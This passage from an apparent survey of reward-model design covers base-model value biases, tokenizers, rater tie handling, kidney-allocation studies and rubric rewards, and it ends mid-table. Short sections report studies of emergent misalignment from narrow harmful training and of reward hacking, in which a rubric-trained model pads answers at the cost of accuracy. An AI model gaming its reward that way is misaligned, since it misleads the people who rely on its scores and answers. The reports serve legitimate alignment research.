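Counting an unmatched token as 0 isn't neutral, because it can make the token more or less likely regardless of what raters would think of the word. Suppose three candidates for a blank are equally likely, and the reward model's estimates for two of them are +2 and +1. The third is unmatched, so it counts as 0. The method favors candidates above the average, which is 1, so the unmatched token becomes less likely. If the other two estimates were −2 and −1, the average would be −1 and the unmatched token would become more likely.

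The practical effect may be small, because the percentages count vocabulary entries, not how often they appear in text. The method still achieved higher rewards than generating several responses and keeping the best, which avoids the problem because the reward model tokenizes finished text. When the researchers used the method for further training, the largest gain in reward was 0.52 with mismatched vocabularies and 0.90 with matching ones, but these figures come from different language models. Tejaswi and colleagues leave a more principled treatment of mismatched tokenizers to future work.

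### Better vocabularies, bytes and larger models

One remedy is to build the vocabulary differently. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) changes how pairs are chosen for joining, favoring languages the tokenizer handles poorly. A larger vocabulary also leaves room for more words, but space used for one language is still unavailable to others. Serval's French–English tokenizer has the same vocabulary size as Mistral's and uses 13% fewer tokens for French news, but 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German.

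Engineers can also drop the learned vocabulary and give the model raw bytes. This removes the influence of word frequency, but not the inequality between languages. The standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic or Cyrillic one, and three for a Chinese character or a Shan letter. Petrov and colleagues found that ByT5, a model that reads bytes, needs 3.94 times as many bytes for Shan as for English, but only 0.87 times as many for Cantonese, whose characters each convey much more than an English letter. In *MAGNET*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues have the model learn where to divide the bytes, which reduces the excessive splitting of non-Latin scripts.

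A third reply is that large models learn to compensate for how text is split. Size alone did not help in the pronoun study, where the untrained 1.4-billion-parameter model was right about "xe" only 0.26% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also found the language bias in two larger models prompted to act as judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, though neither is close to today's strongest models.

Targeted training has worked better. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which reduced its accuracy loss on altered chat comparisons from 15.3 points to 7.9. The improvement extended to types of alteration not included in the training, although accuracy on the original comparisons fell by about 3 points. Such training can offset some of a tokenizer's effects, but engineers then have to decide which texts should count as equivalent. Wu and colleagues chose paraphrases,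 and other developers might add dialects or translations.

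## Choosing the pretrained model

Engineers seldom choose a tokenizer on its own, because it comes with the pretrained model they build on. So do the features. The final layer of a reward model, called the reward head, scores features that the pretrained network computes from a prompt x and a response y. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a paper on persistent errors in reward models, these features are the thousands of numbers in the network's internal state at the last token, h(x, y), so the earlier formula r = w·φ becomes

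r(x, y) = w·h(x, y)

The network developed these features while learning to predict text, before anyone collected approval for the reward model. Choosing a base model therefore takes the place of writing a feature list by hand. The learned features are harder to inspect because the entries of h have no names, whereas a hospital engineer can read the robot's list and notice that noise is missing. Later training usually adjusts h, so the base model determines only its starting point.

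### Scoring every one-word answer

In 2025, Christian and colleagues introduced exhaustive token search, a way to examine a reward model without picking test answers in advance. They asked ten high-ranking public reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Reward models built on Google's Gemma scored about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000.

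One developer trained both a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same approval data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based one mostly to scraps of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that this comes from the approval data, where such words may appear mostly in rejected responses, so an oddity in a reward model may not come from its base model.

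A preference for common words is more likely to come from pretraining, because a network that predicts text has to give common words higher probabilities, while raters have no obvious reason to reward them. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word is, common words still scored higher in two of the ten models when the question asked for the best thing, in five when it asked for the greatest thing, and in eight when it asked for the worst.

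The reward models' rankings also resembled each other more than they resembled people's. The human rankings came from a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users. The users ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it around 320th on average. The website's users aren't a representative sample, though.

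The base model's effect was less clear. On its own, the base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens. But when the researchers also included each reward model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard, the coefficient was 0.69 for position and 0.05 for base model. The two factors overlap because the three highest-ranked models were all large and Gemma-based, and the next six were all Llama-based. Separating their effects requires training reward models from different base models on the same data.

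### Agency and communion

In 2026, after a broader survey of ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, Christian and colleagues replaced their own reading of the word lists with dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One dictionary separates words of agency, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom"), from words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "family"). They scored these words as answers to 27 versions each of the "greatest thing" question and its opposite, the "worst thing" question.

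When the question asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for something bad, both differences reversed. The differences were about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

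A second dictionary covers five moral themes. For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept their direction, which suggests they partly reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

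The researchers then looked for the split between agency and communion in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 nouns as answers. The split appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those that had only been pretrained, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model on approval data.

They confirmed this by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. When developers train a language model to raise its score, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result has a known formula. One can run it backwards to find the reward that would turn one model into another:

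r = β × log(probability in the new model / probability in the old model) + a constant

The ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers dropped β and the constant and multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. A word with a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama scores 0.35 × log 6, or about 0.63. A junk token with a probability of one in ten million in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a larger ratio, but its score is almost zero.

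Of the 85,517 tokens the researchers compared, "Freedom" scored highest in the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

### Whether approval data can erase the difference

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons and settings, and repeated the token search after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly the same. The comparisons pulled the models toward each other. The Gemma-based model's score for "choice" rose and its score for "neighbors" fell, while the Llama-based model's score for "families"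 rose.

They then varied the amount of data and tried a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The last row of the table describes an existing pair of reward models from another team.

| Base models | Number of comparisons | Gap between the finished reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower than at the start, but still present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
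| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, with a different training method | More than 630,000 | Large |

Roughly 100,000 comparisons were enough to offset most of the difference for one pair of base models, on one dimension of value. The Qwen-based model favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and this tendency did not weaken during training. The result in the last row, from 630,000 comparisons, doesn't prove that more data stops helping, because the other team's method is designed to preserve the network's ability to generate text and may also preserve the base model's leanings.

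A likely reason the ranking persists is that few of the raters' comparisons bear on it. Two answers to a programming question rarely differ in whether they put freedom above love, so the raters' choices may do little to change the base model's ranking. The study didn't test this explanation.

The evidence has several limits. Few people ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing in one word. An automated search for longer high-scoring answers found similar patterns, but the researchers didn't test them formally. The reward models they trained had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights. Retraining the whole network might have moved the models further from their starting points. The researchers also didn't train chatbots on the competing reward models to see whether users would notice a difference. A chatbot could inherit values from its own base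 model as well as its reward model's, because training penalizes it for drifting from its starting point.

### Changing only the random seed

Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, architecture and much else, so comparing them can't show which part of pretraining matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and which sample of the text it reads. They then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and size.

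The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source as the training data. At the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% for summaries and 69.2% for helpful replies, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often.

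Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because several of the 16 responses may be about equally good. But ties can't explain all of it, because reward models with a different pretraining seed gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores than models with the same seed did. The difference didn't disappear in larger models.

One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. When scored by a larger reward model, the summaries chosen by a single model beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%.

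Averaging can't remove errors that all the models share. After training on the averaged helpfulness score, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the approval data. Training on the averaged summary score doubled the length of summaries. All five models had the same architecture, the same source of pretraining text and the same approval data, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of using a different corpus.

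### Teaching values early

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the pretraining corpus. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an AI assistant, and had a language model add short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents that applied those values to what each document described. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on them only in the final stage. Both trained on exactly the same tokens overall, and then on the same 300,000 conversations.

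The researchers tested the finished models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. Its choices prioritized truthfulness and justice, while those of the model with late comments prioritized learning and creativity. Varying the share of safety examples in the later conversations from 0 to 60% had little effect on such choices.

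The benefit for these dilemmas appeared only when the conversations in the later training expressed the same values as the comments in a similar way. It shrank when the researchers used the original answers from public datasets instead. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for helping a model resist users who try to trick it into harmful answers.

The experiment used chatbots trained to imitate example answers, not reward models trained on comparisons. The researchers also measured to which of two options a model assigned the higher probability, not what it would write or do. The experiment still shows that identical later training can lead to different choices in new cases, depending on what a model learned first. A useful follow-up would repeat it with a reward head and approval data.

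### Removing a concept before training

The most direct way to test whether a model's existing features shape what it learns is to remove some of them and train it on the same data again. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) did this for a form of generalization in which a chatbot trained on bad advice in one narrow area, such as medicine, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

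Nadaf suspected that the chatbot already had an internal representation of a reckless speaker and that training strengthened it. To find it, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same responses twice, once with a note that the speaker was reckless and once with a note that the speaker was cautious. Since the responses were identical, the difference in the model's internal state reflected who was speaking. For each subject area, four directions of a possible 5,120 captured the main differences.

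Ordinary training on the bad advice made 27.7% of answers to other questions harmful. When Nadaf blocked the reckless-speaker directions throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Blocking the reckless-speaker directions only after training lowered the rate by about a third, so what the network could represent during training mattered.

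The model with blocked directions also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so part of this result may come from the model losing the ability to play a bad adviser. The random directions may also have carried less of the network's activity than the ones Nadaf chose. All the measurements come from one model.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, lost much less of the trained behavior with a milder method. They identified features that could both cause and suppress the harmful answers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then added a penalty for strengthening those features in the harmful direction during training. Across six subject areas, this reduced the spillover by 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. After prolonged training the harmful answers could return, apparently because the network came to rely on other features with the same effect.

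Engineers can edit a reward model's features in the same way. *One Bias After Another* finds a direction p, of length 1, that separates examples with an unwanted property from examples without it. At full strength, the edit subtracts everything that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p·h)p

If engineers remove a direction from the model's representation, the score can no longer depend on it, however often raters reward the property it encodes. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suppressed features related to style in six trained reward models and raised accuracy on the hard part of a standard test by an average of 7.3 percentage points. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) removes the unwanted properties before fitting the Bradley–Terry formula.

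In terms of teaching risk, each method deliberately makes a direction invisible, which is a loss if people care about the property and an improvement otherwise. Numbered steps may add only superficial appeal to a condolence letter but help readers follow instructions for assembling a bed, so someone has to decide which properties count as bias.

### Whether large models converge

The choice of base model may matter less over time. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks develop more similar representations as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture or one learns from images and the other from text. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, gives one reason to expect this. A network that handles more tasks has to satisfy more constraints, and fewer representations satisfy them all. If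 the hypothesis is right, engineers choosing between two very capable base models may be choosing between nearly the same features.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artifact of network size. Common measures of overall similarity give even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of features. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 32 and 48 layers, that means 1,536 comparisons, so the best match may score well by chance.

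To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for example, a picture of a dog no longer lined up with the caption about the dog. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall similarity disappeared. The networks still agreed about neighbors, meaning which items each network places closest to a given item, but not about how close those neighbors were.

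*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the measures in this comparison differed in more than scope. The local measure used only which items were related, while the overall measures also depended on distances. The paper therefore introduces an overall measure that ignores distances. For each network, it connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counts how many links two networks share. Even after the correction for chance, this overlap generally grew with model size, so the convergence isn't only local.

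Agreement weakened, and its growth with model size flattened out, when You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared links to match. This is partly because the requirement was strict. At their middle setting, a link whose two lengths differ by 1% gets only 37% of full credit. But Gröger and colleagues, using a different test, also found that distances don't converge.

Distances matter for reward models because raters' past judgments carry over to a new response in proportion to its similarity to the responses they judged. Suppose raters approved one response and rejected two others, and each judgment counts equally, as +1 or −1. In one base model, a new response has a similarity of 0.9 to the approved response and 0.4 and 0.3 to the rejected ones, so its score is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.2. In another, the similarities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, so the score is −0.2. The sign of the score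 differs even though the judgments are the same and both models rank the three old responses in the same order of similarity to the new one.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures aren't enough to show that two networks represent the same things. Even networks that do represent the same things may rank them differently. Two networks could represent love and freedom equally well and still differ in which one they make the more probable answer when asked what the greatest thing is.

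The available evidence on values points away from convergence. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" widened with model size, in Gemma from 2 to 27 billion parameters and, with one exception, in Llama from 1 to 70 billion. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of early over late comments on the moral dilemmas grew from about 4 to 19 percentage points when they moved from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion one and gave it five times as much text.

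Neither result settles what happens in the largest current models. The first depends on one question put to two older model families, and the second on two small models. A better test would train reward models from several current base models, at several sizes, on the same comparisons. If convergence makes the choice of base model unimportant, the reward models' scores for unrated responses should differ less at larger sizes.

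## What raters are allowed to express

The form people use to record their approval is also a representation. It turns an opinion into a click, a number or a sentence, and the reward model never receives anything the form can't record. Engineers then make further choices when they turn the answers into scores.

| Format | What a rater can record | What engineers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
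| Forced choice | Which option is better | What a choice between equals means |
| Choice with a tie | Also that neither is better | Whether to discard, split or model the ties |
| Graded scale | Also how much better | How far apart the steps are |
| Ratings by attribute | Which option is better in each respect | Which attributes to list and how to combine them |
| Free text | Reasons, doubts and objections | How to turn the text into a number |

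### How a forced choice creates a preference

Suppose three hospitals each show 100 nurses the same two robot runs and make them choose. In the first hospital, every nurse thinks the runs are equally good and picks one at random. In the second, every nurse is torn, because run A is quieter but passes too close to a patient. In the third, the nurses like A slightly better. If 55 nurses pick A in each hospital, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of log(55/45), or 0.20, in all three, even though only the nurses in the third hospital have a weak preference for A.

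A tie button would separate the first hospital from the third, but engineers don't agree on what to do with ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier ranking that counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry formula. In one of them, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

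P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and whatever probability remains after A's and B's chances of winning goes to a tie. With ν = 1 there are no ties. With ν = 2, a third of answers are ties when the scores are equal, but only 7% are when one option leads by 3. The formula therefore treats a tie as evidence that two options are close in value, which would be wrong for the torn nurses in the second hospital. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this confusion by offering "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge" as separate answers.

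*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that preference datasets rarely let raters express indifference, because it seems to convey no useful information. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had no real ties labeled by human raters, because these are expensive to collect.

Raters also have to notice the extra button. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who sees only one of two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she compared both packs will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, such mistakes were typically harmless, but the worst led the robot to learn the opposite of the true reward. Similarly, if raters overlook a tie button, the learner will treat every click on A as a deliberate rejection of a tie.

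Graded scales record more, but the weaker preferences are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot responses on a five-point scale that included "about the same". When ten of them repeated their judgments three days later, they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments were especially inconsistent, so the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. This removes noise but leaves the models untested on close calls.

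Raters can express different preferences depending on whether they see responses one at a time or side by side. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7 and also scored pairs side by side. The two sets of scores implied different preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together.

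When answers are rated by attribute, engineers choose how to combine the ratings. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions on four attributes in a fixed order, and the first attribute on which they differ decides the ranking. Faithfulness to the source documents comes before completeness, so no gain in completeness can make up for an unfaithful answer. A weighted sum of the same ratings would allow that tradeoff. The fixed-order rule produced ties in about two-thirds of 3,600 comparisons, and the developers discarded those ties.

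### When people would rather flip a coin

Experiments on kidney allocation show how much a forced choice can distort the preferences raters express. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people recruited online which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient in each of 15 comparisons, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

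The second group flipped a coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. If they had done so only when the patients seemed equal, discarding the flips or splitting them evenly should have reproduced the first group's results, but neither did. The more popular patient in each comparison received 83% of the votes from the first group, which had to choose a patient. In the second group, that patient received 89% of the votes with the flips discarded and 77% with them split evenly. Both differences from the first group were statistically significant. The effect was clearest in the tenth comparison.

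| How to count the votes | More popular patient | Other patient | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 54 | 6 | 2.20 |
| Coin flips discarded | 22 | 5 | 1.48 |
| Coin flips split evenly | 39.5 | 22.5 | 0.56 |

More than half of the second group wanted to flip a coin here, yet the forced votes looked nearly unanimous. In the first comparison, the forced vote instead made opinion look more divided. It split 38 to 22, while those in the second group who made a choice split 31 to 5. Developers who have only forced choices can't correct for the missing option because they don't know whether the votes overstate or understate agreement.

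In each of the 15 comparisons, the same patient won in both groups, so forcing a choice changed only the margins. But a reward model uses the margins to decide new cases. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. Suppose the votes in the table came from such a pair. Suppose also that in a new pair, the patient who has one more drink a week is younger, and being younger is worth 1 point. A model trained on forced choices would give the kidney to the lighter drinker, because it gives 2.20 points for drinking less. A model trained on votes with the coin flips split between the two patients would give it to the younger patient.

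In a second study, two groups of 132 people each judged 40 random pairs, again with and without the coin. The researchers then tested several explanations for why people flipped it. For 29 of the 106 people who ever flipped it, the best explanation was that they did so when the patients were nearly equal. For 22 it was that both patients seemed deserving, for 11 that the patients were very different, and for 8 that neither seemed deserving. For another 30, a neural network that doesn't identify a reason fit best. These counts are rough because the researchers fitted each explanation to only 20 answers per person, and several explanations predicted the remaining answers about equally well. The counts still suggest that treating every coin flip as a tie in a formula would misrepresent what many people meant.

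### The same attribute, read differently

The patients in these studies have only the attributes that researchers gave them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about such attributes. They first asked which facts about a patient should count. Each participant then explained three choices between patients described by six attributes: expected years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

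Participants often disagreed about what an attribute meant. Some treated dependents as a yes-or-no question, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others cared only about young children, and a few thought counting dependents at all was unfair to people without children. Some saw time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, others as years of suffering, and others as a place in a queue. Most rejected working hours as irrelevant or unfair. Half the participants used thresholds or other readings that a fixed weight per unit can't represent.

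Suppose raters prefer a patient with one dependent to a patient with none, and the reward model learns that this difference is worth 1 point. If the engineer records the number of dependents, a patient with three will score 2 points higher than a patient with one. If the engineer records only whether a patient has any dependents, the two will score the same. The raters' clicks are the same in both cases, and they never learn which method the engineer used.

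In interviews, participants can also express doubts that clicks don't record. Six were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their minds about an attribute as they talked. Two of the three choices came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which gave people the same comparisons in ten separate sessions and found that many changed their answers. In the interviews, participants split 14 to 6 on one of these choices and 12 to 8 on the other. Twenty interviews can show that such differences exist, but not how common they are.

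### Language models that rarely hesitate

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, so it matters whether the models would use a coin-flip option. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models 14 comparisons from McElfresh and colleagues' work, 60 times each. The models mostly agreed with people about age and drinking when patients differed in only one of these, but not about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents. When attributes conflicted, people tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models did the opposite.

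People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for the models. The comparison is a little unfair, because running one model 60 times is more like asking the same person repeatedly than asking 60 people who can disagree with one another. Dickerson and colleagues reply that companies do deploy a single model and query it many times.

The models also rarely flipped the coin when they could. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of them. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. With coin flips allowed, the best of these, Qwen3-14B, went from predicting 45% of people's answers to 66%, about as well as a simple decision tree. All four began to express indecision, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had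 made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The models in this study are well behind today's best, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with current ones.

### Scoring by rubric

Since 2025, developers have widely used rubrics to train models on tasks where no program can check the answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, and a language model judges which criteria a response meets. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes developers using rubrics for open-ended questions and for mathematics, where they can penalize bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

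Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the score as

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

In the earlier formula r = w·φ, each criterion is a feature and its weight is an entry of w. Raters' comparisons provide evidence about the weights, but here the researchers set them by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

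One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the essential one about the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A shorter response scores 3.6/5.3, or 0.68, if it gives the safe dose but leaves out the detailed calculation, the patient's test results and an optional remark. The response with the safe dose would score higher only if an essential criterion weighed more than 1.7.

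*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, since a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit only if a response meets the whole group. Gunjal and colleagues also tested another, in which the judge sees the entire rubric and gives one overall rating. This worked better in their experiments, but nobody can inspect how the judge weighs the criteria.

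The exact weights may matter less than the example suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, a test that uses rubrics written by physicians, compared with 37.2% with the labels. But an average over 1,000 conversations can stay the same while the verdicts on individual responses change.

### Qualities nobody listed

A quality left out of the rubric has a weight of zero, just as collisions did when they were left out of the robot's features. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences of such omissions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using a rubric for each question, and had three stronger models from different companies check the results.

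Some of the apparent improvement came from a weak judge's mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini judged responses to medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake by GPT-4o-mini was to give full credit to a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

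A better judge did not solve the problem of qualities the rubric leaves out, however. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges that assessed overall quality without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria that reward a response for including something, which a model can meet by writing more. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is correlational. Because all the judges were language models, the study also doesn't establish what people would have preferred.

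*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a remedy that randomly drops some criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. This makes a rubric harder to exploit but can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair rubrics before training begins.

### When a model writes the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of their rubrics, because human-written ones are scarce. They compared several sources of reward by training the same model on each and testing it on HealthBench.

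| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A judge's rating from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones, but only when the model had a reference answer. Without one, it also mattered which model wrote the rubric, and scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2% across six models.

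*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test and found a much larger gap. The researchers selected 1,147 comparisons where the worse response might look better, for example because it was longer, and people wrote rubrics for them without seeing the responses. Judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with these rubrics than with ones that models wrote. The models listed explicit instructions well but often missed requirements that people take for granted, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly visitors. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that model-written rubrics were usually sensible but generic, and that models wrote better ones when shown rubrics for similar questions.

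Raters can't easily correct missing criteria of this kind, because training on a rubric doesn't require anyone to compare the responses. If the model that writes the rubric omits the need for rest, the trained system isn't rewarded for providing rest.

### How much rubrics bring into the open

Rubrics make some value judgments visible. A physician who disagrees with the dose of 150 units can find the line that requires it and ask the developers to change it, whereas no single line in a million comparisons states what the raters valued. Similarly, users can read the constitution that a developer publishes for a chatbot and object to its principles.

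But a principle rarely states how much it should count against another. "Be honest" and "be kind" don't settle what to write in a condolence letter, so the rater or model applying them has to decide. Rubrics give weights, but the total can still mislead. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports that three readers scored 30 Korean essays on a 100-point rubric and gave higher totals overall to those written by language models. The paper attributes this to what the rubric rewards and warns against concluding that the models wrote better in every respect.

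The number of criteria is another obstacle. Gunjal and colleagues published their medical rubrics, which contain about 155,000 criteria for some 20,000 questions. Reading each criterion for ten seconds would take about 430 hours, so patients are unlikely to find the value judgments that might affect them.

Editing can also remove disagreement before anyone outside sees it. In *RubricBench*, two annotators drafted each rubric, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on and deleted subjective ones. That is reasonable for a test that needs clear answers. But if developers wrote a kidney-allocation rubric this way, the reviewer would probably delete any criterion about dependents because people dispute whether they should count. The rubric would then give dependents no weight, which is one side's position in the dispute.

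## What the fairness debate over features showed

Researchers who study fairness in prediction have argued for years about which facts a decision may rest on. Whether a patient's dependents should count toward getting a kidney is a question of this kind. Most of the debate has been over systems simpler than reward models. These systems use a list of facts about each person to predict, for example, who will repay a loan or which defendants will break bail.

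The moral questions raised by choosing features are easy to see in these systems. The features have readable names, such as "prior arrests". Each prediction concerns a person who does or doesn't get the loan, so researchers can count who loses. US law also already restricted the use of some features, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from deciding by race or sex. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, trace the broader idea that human values shape technical designs to work from the 1990s, which long remained at the margins of computer science.

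### Leaving out race or sex

The case for exclusion concerns how a decision treats the individual. If a bank turns down one of two otherwise identical applicants because of her race, it wrongs her even if its predictions are more accurate on average. Nobody chooses their race, and many philosophers hold that people should answer only for their choices. Exclusion is also easy to verify, because an outsider only has to read the list of features.

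The main difficulty is proxies, features that carry information about an attribute the engineers removed. Where neighborhoods are segregated, postal code is a strong predictor of ethnicity, so a model that isn't given ethnicity can still score people partly by it. Engineers can remove postal code too, but income, schooling and work history may also correlate with ethnicity, and a model without any of these features would predict very little.

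One argument for including race as a feature is that the same value of another feature can mean different things in different groups. Low medical spending may indicate good health among people who see a doctor whenever they need to, and poor access to care among people who can't. A model can partly correct for this if its inputs include the patient's group. Otherwise it must treat low spending the same way for everyone. Another argument is that researchers need to know who belongs to a group to test whether a system disadvantages it. This supports recording race but not necessarily using it to make predictions, since a team can leave race out of the model and still use it in tests.

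### Which features people consider fair

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a commercial tool that helps judges decide which defendants to release on bail. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information. The table shows the ratings of the 196 participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The remaining answers were neutral.

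| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
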